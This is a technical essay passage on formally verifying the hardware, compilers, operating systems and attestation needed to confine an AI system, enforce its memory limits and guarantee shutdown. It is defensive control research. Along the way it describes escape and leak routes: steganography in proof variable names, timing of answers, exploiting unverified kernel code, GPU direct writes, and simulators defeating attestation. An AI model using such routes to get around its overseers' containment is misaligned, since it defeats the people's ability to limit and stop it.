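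I think this objection is right, and it defeats any claim that a confined system is harmless. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that the system stays within its memory and shuts down on command, provided the operators leave the cable alone. In 2024 Anthropic judged it "probably infeasible" to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. One can accept that judgment and still want proofs of the narrower claim.

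Builders can reduce the problem by restricting outputs to forms that a checker can judge. The operators choose a formal statement, the system looks for a proof, and people see only whether the checker accepted one. This verdict carries one bit, whereas a page of 2,000 characters drawn from 64 symbols can carry 12,000, enough for almost any message. The operators should not read the proof, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and a system could hide a message in its choice of variable names. The system cannot get a false statement past a sound checker, but it keeps a little influence because it can withhold a proof it has found and, unless the operators release all verdicts at a fixed time, choose when to answer. With fixed release times, a hundred questions let the system convey at most a hundred bits, each with a meaning the operators chose.

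They also have to choose their questions carefully, because the checker checks only whether a proof is correct. It would accept a valid proof that a widely used cipher is easy to break.

All this makes the system much less useful. No proof checker can verify that a drug works or that a policy would reduce poverty, so the system cannot advise on either. Mathematicians would get verdicts without the arguments behind them, which many of them value more. Somebody also has to translate each question into a formal statement, and may translate it wrongly. Researchers test for this by checking whether independent translations of the same conjecture are logically equivalent, which catches some errors but not a misunderstanding that all the translations share.

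Programs lose the most under this rule because they are of little use until somebody runs them. A program then leaves the confined machine for another operating environment, which the builders must model before they can prove anything about what the program will do there.

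## Modelling the processor and confirming which machine is running

The proof about the file-reading program assumed that the processor carries out each instruction as its model describes. Builders who rely on the proof need a model of the instructions and reason to believe that the chip follows it. They also need to know that the program is running on that chip and not on a simulator.

### One instruction written out

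An instruction set is the list of machine instructions that a processor offers, with the effect of each one on registers and memory. RISC-V is an open instruction set, which any company may use in its chips. One of its instructions, ADDI, adds a constant to a register. In RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, an ADDI instruction is a 32-bit word with five fields:

| Constant | Source register | Operation | Destination register | Instruction family |
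|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 5 bits | 000 | 5 bits | 0010011 |

The instruction 111111111111 00110 000 00101 0010011 puts the value of register 6 minus 1 into register 5. Its first twelve bits represent −1.

Write the machine's state as (*pc*, *X*, *M*), where *pc* is the address of the current instruction, *X* gives the contents of each register and *M* the contents of memory. If the word at *pc* is an ADDI with constant *i*, source register *a* and destination register *d*, then on a 64-bit machine

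step(*pc*, *X*, *M*) = (*pc* + 4, *X*′, *M*), with *X*′(*d*) = (*X*(*a*) + *i*) mod 2<sup>64</sup>.

The other registers keep their values. Register 0 always holds 0, so writing to it has no effect. The "mod 2<sup>64</sup>" accounts for the wrap-around that was missing from the first proof about the memory counter.

Every instruction has a rule like this, and together the rules define the step from any state to the next. Some rules allow more than one outcome. For example, processors offer a store instruction that succeeds only if no other core has interfered with the address, but may fail even when none has. The model then gives a set of possible next states, and a proof has to cover all of them. A step can also raise an exception, such as when a program loads from a forbidden address. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies a compiler that translates programs while they run, treats every exception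 as a crash, so its proof has to show that no exception occurs.

Rules for commercial processors are much longer than the one for ADDI. In *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS*, Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues (2019) started Linux on a model of an Arm processor. During startup, each instruction called about 800 helper functions on average, for tasks such as checking privileges and translating addresses.

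### Models that engineers can run and reason about

Sail is a programming language for writing these rules. From one Sail text, its tools generate both an emulator, which runs ordinary programs, and definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, which are systems for writing and checking formal proofs. Engineers can therefore test the same text that they use in proofs. The translation into each proof system is still part of the trusted base. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a bug in the translation into Lean.

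RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, has adopted a Sail model as its formal specification. Arm writes its definition in its own language, and Armstrong and colleagues built a tool that translates it into Sail. In 2019 the public part was about 23,000 lines. The Armv9.4-A model that Pérami, Bauereiss and colleagues translated into Rocq in *ArchSem* (2026) has about 400,000 lines. Outsiders wrote the available models of x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors, so a proof about an x86 program also depends on how well those outsiders understood the manuals. Pérami and colleagues mention work at Intel towards a reference model.

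A processor must pass Arm's suite of more than 30,000 test programs before Arm accepts it as compatible. Running the same tests on the model links it to real chips, because both have to give the right answers. Armstrong and colleagues ran the 15,400 tests that their translation could handle. The Sail version failed 24 that Arm's own version passed, and half of those failures came from a square-root operation. For RISC-V, they compared their model step by step with Spike, a widely used simulator, and their work on the model revealed bugs in Spike's address translation.

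Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official RISC-V model while proving properties of a small operating system. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes a separate model with 131 proved lemmas about its instructions, but the official tests still revealed places where people had misread the specification. Lemmas based on the same misreading could not reveal it.

The models also omit some things on purpose. The RISC-V model, for example, does not represent how long an instruction takes. Its list of supported features includes an extension for data-independent timing, with the remark that this has "no impact on model". A proof in this model therefore cannot rule out timing leaks, which a later section covers.

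Devices need their own models. The proof that the toy machine never changes cells outside 64–127 relied on only a store being able to change memory. In a real computer, a disk controller can write to memory directly while the processor does something else, so that step of the proof is false. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore added models of a disk controller, two serial ports, an interrupt controller and power failures to the official RISC-V model. Even a simple device can have awkward rules. In *Formal Co-Validation of Low-Level Hardware/Software Interfaces*, Horn, Tautschnig and colleagues modelled a clock chip whose driver must send a register's number to one address before it reads or writes the value at another. They found a real bug by checking the clock model and driver code together.

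### From the instruction set to the circuit

A circuit also has states and steps, but each step is one tick of its clock. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) automatically translates circuit designs into Lean functions that map the state in one clock cycle to the state in the next. A refinement proof shows that a lower layer, here the circuit, behaves only as the layer above it allows.

The two kinds of step do not line up. Electrical signals need time to pass through a circuit, so designers split the work on an instruction into stages and give each stage a clock cycle. They also start a new instruction before the previous one has finished. *heRVé*, a small RISC-V processor that its designers are still developing, has four stages. With instructions A, B, C and D in order, its first four cycles would ideally look like this:

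| Cycle | Fetch | Decode | Execute | Write back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | | |
| 2 | B | A | | |
| 3 | C | B | A | |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Suppose instruction A puts 7 in register 5 and the next instruction, B, adds 1 to register 5. If B reads the register while decoding in cycle 3, it gets the old value, because A has not yet written the 7. The circuit must delay B or pass the 7 to it directly. A design that gets this wrong may run each instruction correctly in isolation and fail only on certain pairs.

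To state refinement, builders define a function α that takes a circuit state *c* and returns the instruction-level state in which every finished instruction has taken effect and no unfinished one has. They then prove that for every state *c* the circuit can reach,

α(tick(*c*)) = α(*c*) or α(tick(*c*)) = step(α(*c*)).

In each cycle, the circuit completes either no instruction or exactly one, which has the effect the instruction set specifies. By induction, every run of the circuit then matches a run of the instruction-level model, so invariants proved for that model also hold for the circuit.

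A circuit that never finishes an instruction also satisfies the formula, because α(*c*) stays the same forever. Builders therefore need a second theorem, that some instruction finishes at least every *k* cycles. Shutdown depends on this theorem because the toy machine is only guaranteed to halt within 1,000 instructions, which take at most 1,000*k* cycles on a real circuit. With *k* = 50 and a clock running at 100 million cycles per second, that is at most half a millisecond.

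If memory lies outside the circuit, both theorems need assumptions about it. Builders typically assume that memory answers each read with the value most recently written to that address. For the second theorem, they also assume that it answers within a fixed number of cycles, because one lost reply could otherwise stall the processor forever. When a program overwrites its own instructions, RISC-V lets the processor go on fetching the old copies until the program runs an instruction called a fence. Without a fence in the right place, the machine may run a mixture of old and new code, so a proof that covers self-modification has to show that the fence is placed correctly.

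Researchers have completed refinement proofs for small processors, including Silver, which a later section covers. Newer designs often have proofs for only some parts. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* includes a proof that one circuit's arithmetic unit correctly performs a family of integer instructions. *heRVé* proves properties of a mechanism that protects return addresses, but leaves a proof that the whole processor implements RISC-V to future work. Its processor also lacks a multiplication instruction, but software can emulate one. *Verifying Software Emulation of an Unsupported Hardware Instruction* (Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala, 2024) proves for a simple RISC-V system that programs behave the same when an exception handler does the multiplying.

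A verified compiler turns the heRVé design into Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits. Ordinary, unverified tools then turn the Verilog into gates and wiring. The proof also does not cover manufacturing defects or later faults.

### Several cores and weak memory ordering

On a chip with several cores, the cores may not all see the same memory state. Suppose address *x* holds a worker core's memory limit, 200, and address *y* holds 0. A supervising core stores 100 in *x* and then 1 in *y*, to signal that the limit has changed. Between the two stores it runs a barrier, which keeps them in order. The worker's program loads *y*, gets 1, and then loads *x*. On an Arm chip it can still get 200, because the core may load *x* before the value of *y* arrives. This is called weak memory ordering.

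Kaashoek and Zeldovich model the effect with a log of writes. Here position 1 of the log contains "*x* = 100" and position 2 contains "*y* = 1". Each core has a timestamp, which starts at 0 in this example, and a read may use any position from the timestamp onwards. So the worker can read *y* as of position 2 and *x* as of position 0, which gives the old limit. A fence between the two loads moves the timestamp up to 2, the latest position the worker has read from, so the second load must return 100.

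The model has eight cores, and all cores see writes in the same order. The official RISC-V rules also let a chip reorder writes to different addresses, so the theorem does not apply to chips that do this. Tests on a chip cannot settle which rules it follows. According to RISC-V International, researchers ran a library of about 7,000 small multi-core programs on a SiFive board and saw only results that fit a single shared memory. The official rules allow those results, but another RISC-V chip may produce other results that the rules also allow.

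Pérami and colleagues combined Arm's full instruction set with models of memory ordering. They proved, partly on paper and under some fairly minor assumptions, that if an operating system sets up Arm's address tables correctly, no user program, even one written to escape, can reach the memory of the operating system or of other programs. Their Rocq version cannot yet accurately represent certain instructions, including compare-and-swap and most of Arm's newer vector and matrix instructions. They knew of no established models of how operating-system features such as address tables interact with weak ordering on RISC-V or x86.

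### Graphics processors and their number formats

Large AI systems do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which Pérami and colleagues leave out. NVIDIA documents a language called PTX, which its software translates into the instructions of a particular chip. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) formally models PTX and cites an earlier formal analysis of PTX's memory ordering. A proof about a PTX program must still assume that NVIDIA's translator is correct, because NVIDIA does not publish a full definition of the chip's own instructions.

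The arithmetic is also hard to specify. GPUs contain matrix units, which multiply blocks of numbers and add up the products. Take the sum 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>. If the unit keeps 24 significant bits while adding, it loses the 1 and returns 0. With 25 bits it returns 1. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments showing that NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 chips keep 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's matrix units do not conform to the usual floating-point standard because the extra rounding would need relatively expensive circuits.

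Researchers have had to infer the rules by feeding the units chosen numbers. The studies of AMD and NVIDIA chips produced executable models meant to match the hardware bit for bit, and the AMD models cover chips up to the MI300X. In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote a logical model of three NVIDIA generations, the latest being Ampere, from 2020. They contradict earlier reports that these units round towards zero while adding. They also used the model to compare two methods of getting more accurate products from low-precision units, and showed that the newer method, which was supposed to be better, is worse for some inputs.

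A current GPU has public formal models of its programming language and, for some generations, of its matrix arithmetic. NVIDIA and AMD keep the circuit designs of their data-centre GPUs secret, so outsiders cannot attempt a refinement proof.

Omohundro's four constraints can be proved without modelling the GPU's rounding, because builders can treat the GPU like the disk in the last section, as a device that may return any data at all. They still have to limit what else it does. A GPU can write to main memory directly, so the proof needs a circuit that blocks writes outside an agreed area. Pérami and colleagues leave Arm's version of that circuit out of their model too. The resource limit has to include the GPU's own memory, and the shutdown theorem has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor, because a GPU may carry on with work it has already started. Proving constraints on a neural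 network's outputs does require modelling the rounding, since it can change those outputs.

### Measured start-up and attestation

To rule out the perfect simulator described earlier, the real hardware needs a secret that the simulator's owner cannot copy. Chips use such a secret for attestation, which means signing a statement of what they have loaded.

The statement comes from measured start-up. The chip has a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture, and a register *r* that starts at 0. Before the first program hands control to the next one, it computes the next program's hash *h*, a short number calculated from every byte of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The chip then replaces *r* with the hash of *r* and *h* together, and each later program does the same for its successor. After three programs,

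*r* = H(H(H(0, *h*<sub>1</sub>), *h*<sub>2</sub>), *h*<sub>3</sub>).

Each program is recorded before it runs. A malicious program can add entries to the record, but it cannot restore an earlier value of *r*.

To check the machine from outside, an operator sends it a new random number *n*. The chip signs *r* and *n* with a secret key *K*, and the operator verifies the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old signature.

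Within a model of the chip, builders could prove that software can change *r* only in this way, that signing always uses the current *r*, and that *K* affects no output except signatures. From these they could derive a bound on false acceptance, meaning that the operator accepts a signature although no genuine chip has loaded the expected programs. Ignoring the tiny chance that *n* repeats,

P(false acceptance) ≤ P(*K* exists outside the chip) + P(forged signature) + P(two files share a hash) + P(the chip departs from its model).

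Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the two middle terms are very small. The proof excludes other routes, such as a loader that fails to measure a file. It would draw on features like the memory locks in *heRVé*, which let start-up code close off a region of memory until the next reset. Its designers have not yet proved that the locks work.

Attestation can also support a premise that other proofs assume. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem applies to a machine whose memory contains the exact bytes of one operating-system file at every start. The hash of that file in *r* is evidence that the machine started with those bytes in memory. It is not evidence that the program behaves well afterwards, because an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program leaves *r* unchanged. The proof about the program has to establish its good behaviour.

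### Tying a program to one machine

A signature shows that some genuine chip loaded the right programs, but not that this chip is the machine answering the operator. A simulator on a laptop could forward *n* to a real chip and pass the signature back. To prevent this, the measured program can create a fresh pair of encryption keys, keep the private one, and have the chip sign the public one along with *r* and *n*. The operator then encrypts everything for that public key, so the laptop can forward the messages but not read them.

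Even then, the program might run on a second machine at the same time. To ensure that it "runs only on specified hardware", builders must keep it encrypted and release the decryption key only to chips that pass the check. They must also prove that the running program never leaks its own code, which is an information-flow requirement. And they must delete or guard every unencrypted copy, including those on the computers where they wrote or trained the program, because proofs about the chip don't cover those copies.

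The remaining assumptions concern the key *K* and the people who handled the chip. The factory may have kept a copy of the key, or the manufacturer may have certified a key that belongs to a simulator. Someone with the chip in a laboratory may be able to extract the key. A supplier may also have added a hidden circuit, so that the chip signs correct statements about its software but behaves in ways the model rules out.

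Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied these problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for states that want to check each other's use of thousands of AI chips. They write that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips, but they expect that determined states could get round them until much more research is done. The open problems they list include protecting chips against tampering and checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design. They also propose devices outside the chip, such as power meters whose readings investigators could compare with the work the chips' owner has declared. Such devices can be added to existing data centres, and they give some evidence of undeclared work even when *K* has leaked.

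## Modelling the language, the compiler and the operating system

Attestation can confirm which bytes a machine has loaded, but programmers usually write source code, in a language such as C, and prove theorems about that code. A compiler turns it into machine instructions, and an operating system loads the instructions and divides the processor and memory among the running programs. We can apply a theorem about the source code to the running program only once the builders have also accounted for the compiler and the operating system.

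### A flaw that appears in no source code

In his lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson aimed his attack at login, the UNIX program that checks passwords. The attacker takes three steps:

1. He adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of login and inserts instructions to accept a second password, which he chooses.
2. He adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions.
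3. He compiles this altered source once, installs the result as the system's compiler, and puts the original source back.

All the source code on the system is now clean. If a suspicious operator rebuilds the compiler from its source, she has to use the installed compiler, which puts both additions back. A proof from login's source that it accepts only the right password would be correct, but the attacker would still get in.

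*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect this attack without a proof. The operator compiles the compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the installed compiler has not been tampered with, this second result should match it byte for byte. The test assumes that the attacker has not altered both compilers. It shows only that the installed compiler matches its source, so it does not detect ordinary bugs in the source, which both versions would share.

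### What a compiler theorem preserves

To rule out bugs as well, the compiler's authors need formal models of the source language and of the instruction set. Call the record of everything the outside world can observe in one run a behaviour. It includes the inputs the program reads, the outputs it produces and whether it ends. Write *B*(*p*) for the set of behaviours that program *p* can have. If the compiler turns source program *S* into machine code *T*, and *S* never does anything that the language leaves undefined, then the theorem is

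*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

The source program *S* allows every behaviour of the machine code *T*. So if all the behaviours in *B*(*S*) obey a safety constraint, all those in *B*(*T*) do too.

A compiled program need not have every behaviour its source program allows, because a language can leave choices to the compiler. In C, the expression f() + g() may call the two functions in either order. If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the source program allows both "ab" and "ba". A correct compiler may always call f first, so that the compiled program prints only "ab".

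The condition about undefined operations matters a great deal in C. Suppose the earlier memory program guards against *u* + *n* wrapping around by refusing any request for which *u* + *n* < *u*. The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. If *n* is non-negative, the sum then can't be less than *u*, so a compiler such as GCC may delete the check. A proof that assumed overflow wraps around would rely on a check missing from the compiled program, so the proof and the compiler have to use the same model of the language.

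The theorem also covers only what the model counts as observable. The invariant *u* ≤ 200 is about a variable inside the program, and a compiler may merge that variable with another or remove it. Builders can avoid this problem by stating the limit in terms of events that both the source and machine-code models record, such as the program's requests to the operating system for memory. Usually neither model records time. A program that halts in its source model also halts as machine code, but a bound of 1,000 source-level steps does not guarantee a bound of 1,000 instructions.

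### CompCert and its random tests

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, proved a theorem of this form for CompCert, a compiler for nearly all of C. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and each translation has its own proof that the output's behaviours are among the input's. Together, these proofs show that the behaviours of the final assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, are among those of the C program. The theorem does not cover the programs that turn the assembly into bytes and link them with libraries.

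Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have a single correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, but found none in CompCert's proved optimisation passes after about six years of processor time. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, a guide to a verified operating-system kernel, cites this result as evidence that such proofs work in practice.

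The rest of CompCert did have bugs. Its front end, which reads the C text and works out the type of each expression, had no proof at the time and sometimes produced wrong code. Another bug came from the model of the PowerPC instruction set, which omitted a limit on one instruction. That instruction stores an offset in a 16-bit field, so the offset can be no lower than −32,768. For a program with very large local variables, CompCert produced an offset of about −44,000, which the model allowed but the chip's instruction could not hold. The assembler rejected it, so the faulty program never ran.

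CompCert is still vulnerable to the attack Thompson described. It is written in the language of the Rocq proof system, which translates it into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the executable. An attacker who had altered the OCaml compiler could alter every copy of CompCert built with it.

### A compiler that compiles itself inside the proof assistant

CakeML is a compiler for a language of the same name, a dialect of Standard ML. Its authors, among them Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens, proved it correct down to bytes of machine code. They then produced the compiler's own executable without using any earlier compiler:

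1. They defined *compile*, a mathematical function from programs to machine code, in a proof assistant called HOL4, and proved that it satisfies the correctness theorem.
2. A tool generated a CakeML program *K*, together with a theorem that *K* computes the function *compile*.
3. HOL4 worked out *compile*(*K*) by logical steps, which gave a theorem of the form *compile*(*K*) = *m*, where *m* is a particular list of bytes.
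4. Applying the theorem from step 1 to *K* shows that *m*, run on a processor that fits the model, behaves as *K* does. Therefore *m* computes *compile*.

In Thompson's attack, an old compiler inserts code that is not in the source. Here the *m* in the theorem is the executable itself, so an old compiler cannot add anything.

The attacker can still target HOL4, which an ordinary compiler translated. But he would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about *compile*(*K*), and a second proof checker, built by other means, could expose the false theorem. He could also swap the file after HOL4 writes it, but the hashes used in measured start-up would reveal the change.

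CakeML's theorem has one exception that matters for safety constraints. A program in the language model can use unlimited memory, which no real machine has, so the theorem lets the machine code stop early with an out-of-memory error, provided that everything it did up to then was correct. Stopping early cannot break a limit on what a program sends or writes, but it is a serious failure in a program meant to shut another one down. The builders of such a program must also prove that it never runs out of memory.

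Neither compiler accepts Python, the language of most AI software. But if the operating system confines any machine code it is given, builders need compiler theorems only for the few small programs that enforce the confinement, not for the AI program itself.

### seL4, from its specification to machine code

An operating system's kernel is the part that has full control of the processor. Mainstream systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of bugs. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines. It leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs, which it isolates from one another.

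The seL4 kernel has an abstract specification of what each call to it does. A refinement proof, finished on 29 July 2009, shows that the kernel's C code behaves only as this specification allows. For some processors, another proof connects the C code to the machine code.

For that last proof, the developers compile the kernel with GCC, which is not verified, and a separate set of tools then proves that the resulting machine code does what the C code means in the refinement proof. They have to repeat this for each new build, whereas the CompCert and CakeML theorems were proved once for all programs. But they can keep using a fast, familiar compiler without trusting it. If a compromised GCC inserted a back door while compiling the kernel, the machine code would no longer match the C code, and the proof would fail. The precaution is reasonable even without an attacker, because compilers also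 make mistakes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for a case in which GCC 14.2 mistranslated seL4_Yield, the call with which a program gives up its turn on the processor.

The isolation theorems concern the specification, and the refinement proofs carry them down to the code. There are three:

- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without authorisation.
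- **Confidentiality:** it cannot learn another program's information without authorisation.
- **Availability:** it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources.

How much of this a user gets depends on the processor:

| Processor family | C code meets specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
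| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | sources differ |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Each entry holds only for certain boards and settings, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *Verified Configurations*. The Foundation's *seL4 News* reports the completion of the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which is newer than that list. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, includes a proof of the machine code for RISC-V, but *Verified Configurations* gives that proof only for a 32-bit Arm board.

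All of these proofs are for a kernel running on a single core. Heiser says a version with a separate kernel for each core is in progress.

### What the kernel's proofs leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base. The main items are:

- about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code;
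- the hardware, including the caches and the circuit that translates addresses, and the kernel code that manages them;
- every device that can write to memory directly.

The confidentiality proof also covers only the channels in its model, which exclude timing.

Virtual memory is a less obvious weak point. The seL4 kernel uses it to keep programs apart, and the proof fully covers this use. But it also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The seL4 team assumed that this memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and proved a list of conditions meant to justify the assumption. No proof checker can confirm that the list is complete, and the seL4 Foundation admits that readers have to trust the team on this point.

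The kernel's record fits this division well. By the seL4 Foundation's account, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, through more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the hardware assumptions and the start-up code. (The Foundation promotes the kernel, but the code and proofs are public, so others can check the claim.)

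Some of the defects are serious. Release 16.0.0, in July 2026, fixed a fault that let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm. A program could cause the crash by removing a page of memory from use and then asking the kernel to clean that page out of the cache, because the kernel did not check whether the page was still in use. Every earlier version had the fault, including the verified configurations. The proofs missed it because they assume that cache operations are correct. The next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation credits Anthropic with reporting several of the issues.

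The proof narrows the places where a limit could fail to a couple of thousand lines of code and the hardware. An AI system may search these for a failure, but defenders can also concentrate their reviews on them.

### An AI program in one partition

A program on seL4 can use memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that names one object and lists what the holder may do with it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, but they can copy the ones they have, with the same or fewer rights, and pass them on over a channel that permits it.

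Suppose the builders want an AI program to use at most 200 mebibytes of memory. They give it the following:

- capabilities for 51,200 frames, which are blocks of 4,096 bytes, so that it has 209,715,200 bytes in all;
- one thread, meaning one sequence of instructions for the processor to run;
- one channel to a supervisor program, over which it can exchange messages but not capabilities.

The invariant is that every capability the program holds is one of these or a weaker copy. This is true when the program starts. Suppose it is true before some step. An ordinary instruction does not affect capabilities. A call to the kernel can use, copy, weaken or delete capabilities the program already holds. The program could gain a new one only by receiving it from another program, and its single channel cannot carry capabilities. The invariant therefore holds after the step. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues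 proved the general form of this result in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) and called it authority confinement.

The invariant and the integrity theorem together imply that the program can write only to its own frames and send messages only to the supervisor. This is Omohundro's "uses only specified resources" constraint, at least for memory and devices. The argument does not depend on the program's code, so it covers a neural network, a Python interpreter or a program written to escape. It also closes the disk loophole in the first memory example, because the program has no capability for the disk.

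The kernel also needs memory, for instance to keep track of threads. In many operating systems, a program can exhaust the kernel's supply by creating thousands of threads. The seL4 kernel has no supply of its own. To create another thread, a program must first provide free memory, for which it needs a capability of a type called Untyped. Heiser explains that the kernel therefore cannot run out of memory. The AI program in the example has no Untyped capabilities and should not get any. Before release 16.0.0, a program with such capabilities could create everything needed to trigger the cache crash.

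If the supervisor writes to disk whatever the AI program sends it, the storage limit fails even if the kernel works perfectly. The builders therefore have to prove that the supervisor refuses such requests, and a verified compiler can extend that proof to the machine code. The program that hands out capabilities at start-up must also hand out the right ones. On one 32-bit Arm board, a verified initialiser sets up the system to match a written description, which the builders can compare with the assumptions of the isolation theorems.

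Limits on processor time are less fully verified. seL4's confidentiality theorem applies to programs that the kernel runs in separate, fixed time slots, so each program can use only its own slots. A newer version of seL4 enforces more flexible budgets. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10. The proof that this version's C code meets its specification is complete for RISC-V and in progress for 64-bit Arm.

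The supervisor can also provide the shutdown switch by suspending the AI program's thread. The time this takes is at most

(longest wait for the supervisor's turn) + (longest time the supervisor needs) + (longest time the kernel needs).

The schedule sets the first term, and the builders must establish the second. For the third, researchers have analysed the kernel's worst-case running time, recently on open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. The AI program cannot lengthen any of the three if the schedule keeps the supervisor's slots free.

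A large neural network does not fit into this partition because it needs many cores or a GPU, and the proofs cover only one core. None of the verified configurations models the circuit that would block a GPU's writes to main memory, so the builders would have to prove that the driver never lets the GPU make a harmful write. For now, the theorem can cover a small AI program on a single core, or the supervisor of a larger AI program.

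### Verified isolation in commercial clouds

Cloud companies have a similar problem because they run programs on the same computer for customers who do not trust each other. They use a hypervisor, which divides a computer into virtual machines that each run their own operating system. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified part of its hypervisor. It has been in general use since June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that these were the first servers in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation.

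AWS made the proof manageable by splitting the hypervisor into a small Isolation Engine and a larger part. The larger part still decides which virtual machines to create, how much memory each gets and when each runs, but it can no longer access customers' data directly. It must send the Isolation Engine a request for any operation on a virtual machine's memory or registers, and the Engine checks every request before acting on it. The programmers wrote the Engine in a subset of Rust, leaving out features that would have complicated the formal model of the language.

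According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, each operation has a contract, which states what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it ends. For instance, if a running virtual processor asks to be switched on, the Engine returns the error "already on" and changes nothing else. The published theorems are these:

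- **Functional correctness:** if an operation starts in a state that its contract allows, it always finishes in the state that the contract requires, without memory errors or crashes.
- **Confidentiality:** if two states look the same to an observer before a step, they look the same afterwards, except for information that the specification permits the Engine to release.
- **Integrity:** an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of the others unchanged.

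The theorems do not yet cover the whole Engine. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that the Engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but later documents describe narrower coverage. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the covered parts as the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and some handling of memory faults and similar errors. They plan to add the management of attached devices and the virtual interrupt controller. The processor has 192 cores, and the team separately verified the locks that coordinate work between them, using other tools.

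Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the proofs' assumptions. The proofs therefore don't rule out a Thompson-style attack on that compiler, although the equivalent attack on seL4's compiler would fail where the kernel's machine code has its own proof. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the Engine's source code and proofs, while those for seL4 have been public since 2014.

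Saidi also calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Columbia Engineering (2021) had made nearly the same claim for SeKVM, a research system that protects virtual machines on several cores. Amazon Science's narrower claim, that Nitro is the first in a commercial cloud, is easier to defend. The European company Neutrality is building Atoll, a competitor based on seL4, and advertises a mathematical proof of isolation between customers. Since 2024, the carmaker NIO has sold electric cars that run seL4.

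The proofs would guarantee less about an AI program in one of AWS's virtual machines than about the program in the seL4 partition. For the operations it covers, the integrity theorem shows that the AI program cannot alter another customer's private data. But none of the theorems limits how much memory the program receives or guarantees that it stops on command, because the unverified part of the hypervisor makes those decisions. Nor do they restrict what a virtual machine sends over a network connection. AWS set out to protect customers from one another, not to limit how much memory a customer can buy.

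## Joining the layers into one theorem

Separate theorems about the processor, the compiler and the start-up code may not fit together, even if every proof is correct. Suppose the compiler's theorem assumes that register 1 holds the address where free memory begins, but the start-up code is proved to put the size of free memory there. Both theorems are true, yet the program will write to the wrong place. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) traces such bugs to developers of neighbouring layers working from subtly different assumptions. If the developers prove both layers against the same formal model of the interface, one of the proofs will fail and reveal the mismatch.

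An end-to-end theorem links a specification to the lowest modelled layer through proofs about every layer between them. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) proved one for programs compiled with CakeML to run on Silver, a simple processor they designed. Their main example is a program that counts the words in a text.

### The word-count program, layer by layer

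Let *W*(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is the correct output for the input text *x*. The specification splits *x* at its spaces and counts the pieces, so *W* holds if *x* is "a proof checker" and *y* is "3".

The first theorem is that the source program *P*, in the formal model of the CakeML language, always ends successfully and prints some *y* for which *W*(*x*, *y*) holds. It does not involve a compiler or a processor.

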